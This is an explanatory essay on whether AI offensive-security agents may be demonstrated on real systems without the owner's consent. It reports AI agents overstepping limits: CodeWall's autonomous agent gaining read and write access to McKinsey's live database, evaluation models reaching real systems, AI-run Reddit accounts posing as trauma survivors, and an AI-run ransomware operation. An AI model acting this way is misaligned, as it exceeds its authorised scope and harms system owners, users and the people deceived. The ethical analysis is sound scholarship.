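# The ethics of demonstrating offensive AI on real systems without consent

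## What a live demonstration is and what makes it contested

A live demonstration proves that an attack on computers works by carrying it out on a system in real use, such as a company's customer database, instead of on a copy or a simulation. Security researchers did this long before AI could do it well. As of late 2026, AI agents can break into networks with little or no human help. Vendors want to prove this to convince buyers that their products work, and researchers want to prove it so that governments take a danger seriously. A break-in at a well-known organisation persuades both audiences faster than a test score does. The dispute is over whether anyone may break into a system whose owner has not agreed (a non-consenting target) and, if so, how far inside they may go.

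### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a proof-of-concept exploit is working code that shows the vulnerability is usable. Finding a vulnerability is not the same as having an exploit for it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that even one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise its Firefox browser, because real attackers have to chain several together to get through the browser's layers of defence.

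An autonomous agent is an AI model connected to tools that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, contrast these agents with older attack tools, which follow fixed rules and give much the same output every time. An agent's actions vary from run to run, its effects on a target are open-ended, and its user needs far less skill. Older tools sometimes had one of these properties. A network scanner could disrupt fragile machinery in a power plant, but few people could get near the plant to run it. Happe and colleagues argue that agents are new in combining all three, so a limit on one no longer makes up for the lack of limits on the others. The person who starts an agent in a live demonstration therefore cannot list beforehand everything it will do to the target.

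Two customs govern what happens to a vulnerability after someone finds it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and the public later, leaving a few days to several months for a fix. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, allows 90 days. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for months after the fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details as early as possible. Its supporters argue that publicity forces makers to act and that defenders need to know. Both customs mainly cover what a finder should do with knowledge of a vulnerability, while most of the dispute over live demonstrations is about how the finder may get that knowledge.

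### Where an attack can take place

The easiest case morally is an attack on the tester's own copy of some software, or on a test range, which is an isolated network built to imitate a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, spent two weeks running various models against a staging (rehearsal) copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real issues. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes related trials of frontier models in the British government's cyber defence.

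Testing an AI on a private copy of software can still have consequences outside the laboratory. OpenAI was measuring how well its Astra model could write exploits for known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, when the model found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't break into anyone's computer, but it learned of flaws that affect everyone who runs the same software. It is now reporting them to the maintainers.

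The next type is the consented live test, which is run on a system in real use with its owner's agreement. It is usually a penetration test, in which testers look for a real vulnerability and exploit it. The tester and owner agree in advance on "rules of engagement", which specify which machines are in scope, which methods are prohibited, and whom to call if something breaks. An owner can consent to testing on its own machines, but it is less clear that it can consent for the customers whose records are stored on them.

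A bug bounty is an owner's standing offer to pay for vulnerability reports within a stated scope. The owner consents here too, but does not choose who tests or when. Even when testers follow the rules, handling their reports takes time. The cURL project, which maintains a networking tool used by billions of devices, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated reports swamped its maintainers. Happe and colleagues report that about 15% of submissions had succeeded over the long run, but 5% did in 2025. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. Many organisations publish a disclosure policy, which is looser than a bounty and states how to report vulnerabilities and which testing the organisation accepts. People disagree about whether such a policy amounts to consent. The security company CodeWall relied on one when its agent entered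 a system of the consultancy McKinsey.

Without any agreement, a tester can still look at what a system shows every visitor and infer that a flaw is probably present. Most people in the field find this tolerable in moderation. It is not always harmless, as the power-plant scanner shows, and the owner can deny the tester's inference.

Entering a non-consenting system is the hardest case, and the word "entering" covers acts of very different weight:

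- **Confirming a flaw.** The tester does the least that will show the way in is open, for example by retrieving a dummy record that the tester created, and stops.
- **Reading data.** The tester, or the agent, looks at information belonging to the owner or its users. The loss of privacy is complete at that moment. Deleting the copies afterwards limits further harm, but the users have only the tester's word for it.
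- **Changing data.** The owner can no longer be sure which of its records are true, and other people may already have acted on the altered ones.
- **Leaving something behind.** A file, an account or a running program stays on the system after the tester has gone. The owner has to find it, and someone worse may find it first.

This order is rough, since reading a million medical files is surely worse than altering one line in an unused table. A human tester can decide at each step whether to go on, but an agent told to "get in and prove it" may move from confirming a vulnerability to reading data within seconds, without anyone deciding that it should.

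### Who bears the risk and who gains

The owner faces downtime and the cost of an investigation. A tester's good intentions do little to reduce that cost, because in the first hours an uninvited test and a crime look alike in the logs. The test may also harm bystanders, meaning anyone besides the tester and the owner whom it may affect. The owner's users could lose their privacy or a service they depend on. Other bystanders include companies that share the same servers and people who run the same flawed software elsewhere and are still waiting for a fix.

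The vendor gains publicity and a sales argument, and the researcher gains a finding and a reputation. The public may gain an early warning, and the owner often gets a free vulnerability report, a benefit that critics of uninvited testing tend to overlook. Still, the person who decides to run the demonstration is nearly always among those who benefit from it, while the people whose data is at stake have no say. When a human tester's demonstration goes wrong, it is at least clear whom to blame. Happe and colleagues argue that using an agent spreads responsibility across its user, the toolmaker and the company that trained the model, and that a user who delegates the work remains responsible for whatever was foreseeable.

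### What AI agents can do in late 2026

How much these risks matter depends on how capable the agents are, and that changed several times in 2026. AISI's early test ranges were The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used per attempt, so each doubling of computing power produced a similar gain, with no sign of levelling off.

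In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a model from Anthropic became the first to finish the corporate attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same work would take a human about 20 hours. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI also used a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate how quickly the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability was growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The spring models beat both trends.

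Those ranges were easy targets without active defenders, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

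The result is strong but has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further caveats from the technical report. No security team, human or automated, was responding to the intrusion. The network was small and ran entirely on the fictional company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Despite such limits, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

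OpenAI rates both models "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk, and AISI considers its results to support that rating. One way for a model to reach this level is to develop working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. AISI's evidence comes from an imitation of a real system, so showing directly that a model meets this criterion would require testing it on real ones.

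Defenders have used the same abilities on a large scale. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with a 2025 monthly average of 21.5, by Happe and colleagues' account. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and a few dozen more fixed in other releases that month. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla was working on its own software, and it assumes that a serious bug is exploitable and fixes it, generally without building an exploit to check. An owner willing to act on that assumption needs no live demonstration, so the case for one has to rest on owners or audiences who won't act without proof that a bug is exploitable.

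Software makers have continued to issue many fixes. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 167 security patches in a single Firefox release in late October. That number is hard to compare with April's monthly total, partly because Firefox now has a faster release cycle. Mozilla has also begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its own staff find, instead of grouping them, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts of catalogued vulnerabilities are not in themselves a reliable measure of security. Other projects are also issuing many fixes. On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand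 vulnerabilities in a month.

At that point officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Many of the attackers used agent software designed for red teaming (authorised mock attacks), so tools built for tests with consent were already being used on people who had not given it. Some intrusions had no criminal behind them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from four leading companies reached real systems during security evaluations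 in the summer.

### The four views and the facts that divide them

Some people hold that the owner's consent is always required, because an uninvited entry wrongs the owner and the users whatever the tester learns from it. A more permissive view is that a published disclosure policy is consent enough, because an organisation that invites vulnerability reports has accepted the testing that produces them. Others believe that public benefit can replace consent, at least where a flaw endangers many people and the owner will not act on a quieter warning. The most restrictive view, which concerns the capability more than the target, is that some attacks are too dangerous for anyone to demonstrate, even with permission, because a demonstration teaches others to repeat them.

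These moral positions each depend on claims that evidence could support or weaken. If testing on a range as demanding as Zero Energy proves nearly as much as testing on a real network, the argument from public benefit is much weaker. If nobody can reliably keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits, consent to a narrow test may in effect be consent to a much wider one, and a promise to stop at confirming a flaw offers little assurance. It also matters whether publishing exploits and agents helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may well be different in 2026 than it was ten years ago. If some trusted body could certify that a capability is real without enabling anyone to copy it, vendors and researchers would have far less reason to prove it on a stranger's system.

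## The view that the owner's consent is always required

The simplest of the four views is that the owner's consent is always required. Most of the arguments for it were made when all intruders were human.

### Spafford's case against break-ins

In November 1988 a program by Robert Morris, then a graduate student, spread to thousands of machines on the early internet and slowed many of them until they could no longer do their normal work. Some people defended Morris by arguing that his Internet Worm had exposed security flaws that everyone would otherwise have ignored. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, disagreed in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?*, which he first circulated as a technical report in 1990 and published as a journal article in 1992.

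Spafford judges an act by asking whether we would find it sensible and proper if everyone did it. He leaves the results aside because nobody can know them when deciding whether to act. The worm, for example, left its victims with a great deal of cleaning up, led some sites to leave the network, prompted new bills in Congress and perhaps inspired imitators.

Spafford also doubts the factual claims behind the defence. A month before the worm, Morris had reported a flaw in a file-transfer program, and an official fix was available within weeks, so he did not need to attack anyone to be heard. Many owners could not have repaired their systems even with a warning, because they depended on a vendor for maintenance and could not afford their own support. Spafford compares breaking in to publicise a flaw with setting fire to a shopping centre to publicise a fire hazard in one of its shops.

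His best argument concerns the intruder who does no damage. An administrator who discovers an intrusion cannot accept the intruder's assurance that he was "just looking", because someone who had done damage would say the same. The administrator has to check the whole system, and nobody can fully rely on it in the meantime. This harm comes from the owner's uncertainty, which the intruder cannot remove by behaving well. An AI agent makes the problem worse. A human intruder knows roughly what he did, but someone who launched an agent has to work out what it did from its logs, and the owner then has to trust both the person and the logs.

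Spafford allows a narrow exception for emergencies. If a patient will die without medical data on a computer and nobody can find the authorised users, breaking in may be the right thing to do. He mentions national security as another possible ground. His abstract calls such break-ins ethical, but in the body of the paper he says they remain unethical but prevent a greater wrong, much like killing in self-defence. If they remain unethical, the intruder presumably still owes the owner an explanation and payment for any damage.

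A live demonstration does not fit this exception under either reading. In the medical emergency, getting the data saves the patient. A demonstration saves people only if others hear of it, believe it and act on it, and they could often have learned the same thing in another way.

The question "what if everyone did it?" is less decisive than Spafford suggests, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be intolerable if people entered any system they were curious about, but it might be acceptable if they did so only when a flaw endangered thousands and the owner had ignored repeated warnings, and if they stopped at a dummy record. That depends on people judging these conditions honestly, which defenders of the absolute rule doubt. The person judging usually gains from going ahead, and an exception that testers apply to their own cases is unlikely to stay narrow.

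### Why an undetected entry can still wrong someone

Suppose the owner never finds out, so nobody has to pay for an investigation. *Beyond the Harm Principle*, by the philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006), describes a similar case, in which someone enters a stranger's home without permission, naps in the bed and leaves. Nobody ever learns of it, and it has no effects. Ripstein is arguing against John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The nap harms nobody, yet most liberals would want the law to prohibit it. Ripstein instead proposes a "sovereignty principle" based on each person's independence. On this view, the napper wrongs the owner by making a decision about her home that was hers to make.

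A tester who opens one file, copies nothing and leaves no trace has done much the same as the napper in Ripstein's example, who sleeps in someone else's bed without permission and damages nothing. If Ripstein is right, the owner can have a valid complaint even if the tester did no harm.

In *Harm Principles*, the legal philosopher James Edwards accepts that the napper wrongs the owner, but he thinks that preventing harm can still explain why the law should prohibit such visits. He compares a world that prohibits all trespass with one that prohibits only harmful trespass. In the second, more people would let themselves into other people's homes expecting to do no harm, and some would be mistaken, for instance because an occupant they thought was on holiday was at home. Other people would spend money on extra security or feel less able to enjoy their homes. A ban on all trespass therefore probably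 prevents harm, even though a particular visit may do none.

This reasoning applies fairly easily to computers. If anyone who meant well could enter a system, some would break things by accident, real attackers would claim to be testers, and owners would have more intrusions to investigate. However, Edwards defends a prohibition by its likely effects, and a small, well-supervised exception might not cause these problems. Ripstein's account leaves less room for such an exception, because the supervisor would be giving permission instead of the owner.

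Ripstein's principle is difficult to apply here, partly because it concerns individuals, while the owner of a computer system is usually a company or a public body. A consultancy probably has no private sphere comparable to a person's home, but the users of a system do. A patient loses control over who knows something about her when a stranger reads her record, even if she never finds out. The argument from harmless trespass is therefore stronger on behalf of the users than on behalf of the owner.

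The owner's consent may not cover the use of other people's data. A patient gives her details to a hospital so that it can treat her, and it is not obvious that she thereby allows the hospital to show them to a security company or an AI model. Taken to its conclusion, this objection would require every user's agreement before any test on a live system, which no large organisation could obtain. Contracts, duties of confidentiality and dummy records are the practical substitutes. The defensible form of the view is that the owner's consent is always necessary, which leaves open whether it is enough.

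### The Menlo Report and a single hospital record

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) gives computer researchers guidance that covers both owners and users. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of American research ethics, to research on computers and networks. The report, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, keeps Belmont's three principles, adds a fourth, and extends protection to anyone the research might harm, including people who are not its subjects.

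Suppose a researcher points an AI agent at a hospital's booking system without asking the hospital. The agent gets in and stops after reading one patient's record, which shows an appointment at a cancer clinic. The researcher reports the flaw to the hospital the same day.

**Respect for persons** requires that people take part in research voluntarily, after an explanation they understand. Here neither the hospital nor the patient has agreed. Under US rules, a research ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the subjects receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The researcher would struggle to show that asking was impracticable, since the hospital could have approved a test and created a fictitious patient for the agent to find. Dittrich and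 colleagues accept that a network's owner may sometimes consent for users whom researchers cannot practicably ask, so the hospital's agreement might have covered the patient as well. They also warn that consent to one research purpose does not extend to another.

**Beneficence** means avoiding harm and weighing the probable benefits and harms for everyone concerned. Only benefits to society count, so a vendor cannot include its own sales. In this case the benefits are a repaired booking system and perhaps a warning to other hospitals with the same software. The harms are the loss of the patient's privacy, the cost of the hospital's investigation and the risk that the agent disrupts bookings as it breaks in. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the agent also sends the record outside the hospital when it reads it. The researcher could have proved the same point without exposing a patient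 by using a booking she had made in her own name.

**Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. Dittrich and colleagues object to choosing a group of people simply because it is convenient. Someone planning a demonstration has a reason to look for a system that is easy to enter, and that system may well belong to an underfunded hospital. Its patients carry the risk, while the vendor's richer customers get the better product. The same objection does not apply to choosing a hospital that has volunteered.

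Under the principle of **respect for law and public interest**, which was only implicit in the Belmont Report, researchers should find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and answer for what they do. The researcher who reports the flaw on the same day does well on openness, but even a board's waiver would not have protected her from laws that require the owner's consent. Where the law conflicts with the public interest, Dittrich and colleagues would let researchers break it if they have an ethically defensible justification and are ready to accept the consequences.

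All four principles count against this demonstration, but *The Menlo Report* sets no absolute rule. It allows waivers and cautions that trying to avert every risk can discourage useful research. Its examples of when asking for consent is impracticable include measuring internet traffic from millions of users and studying networks of hijacked home computers. These cases differ from that of a hospital, which researchers can contact directly.

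### Unauthorised access in US and UK law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). A person breaks it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in effect means almost any machine on the internet. The prosecutor does not have to prove damage. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a vendor that broke into a system to advertise its product could face the longer sentence.

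The US statute also covers the cost that Spafford described, because it defines "loss" to include the expense of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. A victim whose losses reach $5,000 within a year can sue. Even a short professional investigation could cost that much, so a tester who read one record and left might still be liable to the hospital.

In Britain, a person commits an offence under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* by causing a computer to perform any function with the intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. This applies even if the person never gains access, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so an operator who told an agent to break in wherever it could would not escape liability by letting the agent choose the target.

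The requirement of knowledge matters more when an agent exceeds the limits it was given. A person who set those limits in good faith may not have known at the time that any access would be unauthorised. On the wording of section 1, that person may have committed no offence, although the owner has suffered the same intrusion.

Good intentions are not a defence under either law, although prosecutors may decline to charge good-faith research. The laws are close to the absolute rule in that respect, but whether access is lawful normally depends on permission from whoever controls the computer. The people whose records it holds do not have to consent separately.

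### Three studies that went ahead without consent

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software by submitting small, plausible fixes. They sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from email addresses that hid their identity. They said that they pointed out the flaws before anyone could adopt the patches and that none of the bad code reached users. The university's review board decided that this was not research on human subjects.

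The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021, after another member of the same group had sent patches that looked similar, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had already accepted. Kernel developers then re-examined 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that the great majority were sound. Nobody had broken into a computer, but the experiment had done the kind of harm Spafford described, because the maintainers could no longer trust the university to say which of its patches were harmless and had to check them. Wu and Lu could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling the individual reviewers.

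From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on people's opinions, using AI-run accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as people with particular histories, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Some replies used a model's guesses about the recipient's age, sex and politics, based on their earlier posts. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI content. A university ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

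When the researchers revealed the experiment, the forum's moderators complained. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the findings as important and called the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer condemned the experiment on moral and legal grounds and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. They had argued that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems could be, since malicious actors could already use them. Someone who breaks into a computer to make a point could make the same argument. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members.

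Of the three cases, the one closest to a live demonstration attracted the least attention. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran most of their tests on their own isolated websites, each with a known flaw. Their best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, broke into 11 of the 15 sites within five attempts. They then ran it on about 50 real websites, and it found a vulnerability in one. They tried without success to contact the owner, did not name the site, and reported that it held no personal information.

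Under the absolute rule, Fang and colleagues' test on real websites was wrong because the owners had not agreed to let an autonomous agent look for ways to attack them. The test did produce a useful result. The agent succeeded on only one of 50 real sites, compared with 11 of 15 sandboxed tests, though some of the real sites may have had no flaw to find. The mild reaction to the study is poor evidence that it was more acceptable than the other two, because the kernel maintainers and the forum's moderators found out and could object in public, while the website owners may never have known.

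### What researchers report and what conferences require

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) gives broader evidence of how researchers usually behave than three cases can. It audits 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present autonomous attacking agents and report results from running them. A Scopus search in June 2026 produced 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified, and the citations of two early papers led to another 19. Happe scored every paper on eleven aspects of ethics reporting, such as whether it names the people affected and advises defenders. Two AI models scored the papers separately as a check, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements.

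Happe and Cito found that 31 papers (57%) mention dual-use risk, the risk that others could use the agent to do harm. Only eight (15%) report a concrete mitigation, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders specifically on how to counter AI attackers. The number rises to 17 if general security advice is included. 91% describe measures to protect the experiment itself from the agent.

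The audit's most relevant result on consent concerns ethics review. It counted review as potentially relevant to ten papers because their tests involved human participants, other people's systems or a target that the agent reached over the public internet. One of the ten mentions an ethical screening, and the other nine report no review. In four of those nine, the agent contacted only a system that existed for testing. Happe and Cito included them because an agent with internet access might reach someone else's machine by mistake. The audit covers only what the papers report, so some may have had reviews they didn't mention.

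The remaining 44 papers apparently did not use live third-party targets, which weakens any claim that an absolute rule would stop research on attacking agents. However, the audit excludes industry threat reports, so it cannot show how vendors behave. Consent to a test also does not prevent later misuse of the agent. Half of the papers released their code or attack prompts, and a reader can use an agent that behaved well in a laboratory against a stranger's system.

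Conferences can pressure academic researchers because they decide which papers to publish. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply. "Conditional" in the table means the requirement applies only in some circumstances or the conference merely encourages it.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Mitigations |
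|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not specified | Required | Not specified |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

USENIX Security lets authors list risks they have not mitigated, and expects them to weigh the harms and explain why they decided to proceed. Every conference except EuroS&P and AsiaCCS refers to the Menlo Report, directly or indirectly, and has conditional rules on ethics review and coordinated disclosure.

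The requirements that Happe and Cito list do not include the owner's consent. A committee could still reject a paper over an illegal break-in, but the rules mainly require authors to identify and weigh harms, which is closer to the Menlo Report's approach than to Spafford's. Happe and Cito suspect that authors can meet most of the rules by documenting dangers without reducing them. They go further in some respects in their own checklist, where they would involve an ethics board whenever a test affects people or third-party systems, even if those people have consented, or whenever the agent reaches its target over the public internet.

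### Hard cases for an absolute rule

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, wrote similar dilemmas about security research. They compared consequentialist reasoning, which is based on outcomes, with deontological reasoning, which is based on duties and rights, without arguing that either was correct.

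In one scenario, researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device whose maker has gone out of business, so nobody can issue a fix. The device greatly benefits its patients, and an attack is unlikely. Someone who looks only at outcomes may prefer silence, because news of the flaw could frighten patients into giving up a device they need. Someone who starts from the patients' rights may insist on telling them, out of the same respect for persons that is the main reason for forbidding uninvited entry. If the researchers examined their own device, the consent rule permits the way they found the flaw but does not settle whether they should reveal it.

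Suppose that a flaw in a hospital's network puts patients' lives at risk, the hospital has dismissed three warnings, and the regulator will not act without proof. A single unauthorized entry that reaches only a dummy record is certain to get the flaw fixed. A rule that always requires the owner's consent would still forbid the entry. Spafford could treat the case as one of his emergencies, but then his exception would cover some demonstrations.

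A defender of the rule can also object that real testers lack the certainty stipulated in a trolley problem. They cannot be sure that the regulator will give way or that the agent will stop where it should. This is a good reason to distrust testers who claim to have found the exception. But it supports the rule only as the safest policy for people who make mistakes, which is a weaker claim than saying uninvited entry is wrong whatever the facts.

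The most practical objection to an absolute rule is that criminals ignore it. If honest testers stay out of real systems, criminals will know which attacks work there, but the public won't. This objection is stronger now than it was in Spafford's day. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, a ransomware operation from July 2026 that was the first on record to be carried out entirely by an AI model. They also cite a case in which someone used open-source agent software to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

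Spafford answered the claim that "the bad guys" already know about security weaknesses by writing that not every computer burglar knows every weakness unless someone provides a detailed analysis. This is a better argument against publishing the details of an attack than against demonstrating one, because a tester can announce a break-in without explaining how it worked.

A stronger answer is that the rule forbids only uninvited entry and still allows other ways to warn the public. People can learn about JadePuffer from reports of the crime, without a researcher repeating it. AISI showed what GPT-6.2 Astra could do on an imitation network, and a live test with the owner's consent can add some of the realism that an imitation lacks. Where testers can obtain the software or the owner's cooperation, the public loses fairly little under the rule.

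The drawback of always requiring the owner's consent is greatest for services that run only on their owner's servers. An outsider cannot install a private copy of a hospital's hosted booking system, and if the hospital refuses all testing, its patients may have no way to learn that their records are exposed until a criminal has read them. Defenders of the absolute rule have to accept that risk or let someone other than the tester, such as a regulator, order a test.

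## The view that a published disclosure policy counts as consent

Someone who accepts that uninvited entry is wrong can still ask whether a published disclosure policy is an invitation. CodeWall, a London security start-up, defended its break-in at McKinsey in early 2026 by arguing that such a policy is one.

### CodeWall's entry into McKinsey's chatbot

McKinsey built Lilli, a chatbot and search tool, for its staff of more than 43,000, who use it to discuss strategy, client work and possible mergers. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall pointed an autonomous agent at it. The agent had no password or inside knowledge, and no human directed its steps. CodeWall reported in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole live production database. The flaw was an SQL injection, a decades-old type in which a system treats a visitor's input as part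 of a database command. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack used $20 of AI processing. He also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research library. It also reports that the agent used another flaw to read individual employees' search histories. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape its answers, so a malicious intruder could have quietly altered the advice that consultants received. CodeWall does not report changing anything. A person close to McKinsey disputes part of the list in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, saying that the agent reached only the names of the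 files, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and "never at risk".

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The head of security replied the next day asking for evidence, and McKinsey closed the exposed entry points that day. CodeWall published its article on 9 March. The article ends by inviting "design partners", organisations that want its agents to test their systems continuously, and gives a contact address beginning with "hackus". Price was then the company's only employee. In October, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, the company formally launched with new funding, and its break-ins at McKinsey and two other consultancies served as evidence that the product works. For paying customers, the agents operate "within authorized scopes".

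### Price's argument and the replies to it

The Stack asked Price whether an unsolicited test might get him into legal trouble. He said CodeWall had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which in his view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He said he had reported the flaw immediately and asked for safe harbour, and that McKinsey's team had then read and amended the article before the two sides agreed on a publication date. CodeWall also says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, determine its "scope and impact" and document the evidence.

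The argument has merit because an outsider usually cannot find a flaw in a hosted service without probing it, so an owner who asks for reports must expect some probing. The owner also writes the policy and can exclude whatever it likes, so it seems fair to read an unclear policy in the tester's favour, much as courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it. A tester who relies on a policy is also following limits that somebody else set, which partly answers the worry that testers will make exceptions for themselves.

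McKinsey has not publicly accused CodeWall of anything. It told reporters that it had fixed the flaw within hours and that an outside forensics firm had helped it look for signs of wider access. The investigation found no evidence that client data or confidential client information had reached "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". The word "other" implies that CodeWall was itself unauthorised, although whoever wrote the statement may not have intended that. The assurance covers clients' information but not the messages and search histories of McKinsey's own staff. *Incident 1412* in the volunteer-edited AI Incident Database also describes the access as unauthorised, but an editor based that description on CodeWall's article, and it does not settle what the policy permitted.

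The most careful criticism comes from the security commentator Edward Kiledjian. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026), he accepts that the vulnerability was probably real and serious, but objects that neither CodeWall nor independent reporters have confirmed that Lilli's production system was within the scope of McKinsey's disclosure policy. McKinsey publishes the policy through HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure and bounty programmes. Kiledjian argues that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to go through a production database.

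Kiledjian also complains that CodeWall blurs the difference between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. The difference matters for consent as well as accuracy, because many policies let a tester discover that data is exposed but forbid looking at it. He thinks nine days was too short a time to fix the flaw, look for variants and find out whether anyone else had used it. Price can reply that McKinsey agreed to the date.

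XBOW, another vendor of AI testing agents, holds a much stricter standard. Its *Ethical Considerations in AI-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) states, "Technical access is not permission." XBOW wants written approval before an agent probes anything, with a list of targets, excluded third parties, test accounts and prohibited actions, and a way to pause the test. It sells tests to customers who have signed such approvals, so the standard suits its business. The standard also describes commissioned tests, which are easier to document than a stranger's response to a public notice. Still, it makes it hard for Price to claim that any company in the trade would have done what CodeWall did.

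### What a disclosure policy can authorise

Price's argument depends on what an owner has written, and policies vary widely. A listing on HackerOne does little to show what an owner permits, because under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* each organisation sets its own scope and conditions. Some policies mainly explain how to report a flaw. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of the CCC, which advises the British government on climate change, applies to vulnerabilities that the reader is "considering reporting". NCC Group, a security company, warns in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that the policy "is not an invitation to actively scan" its systems.

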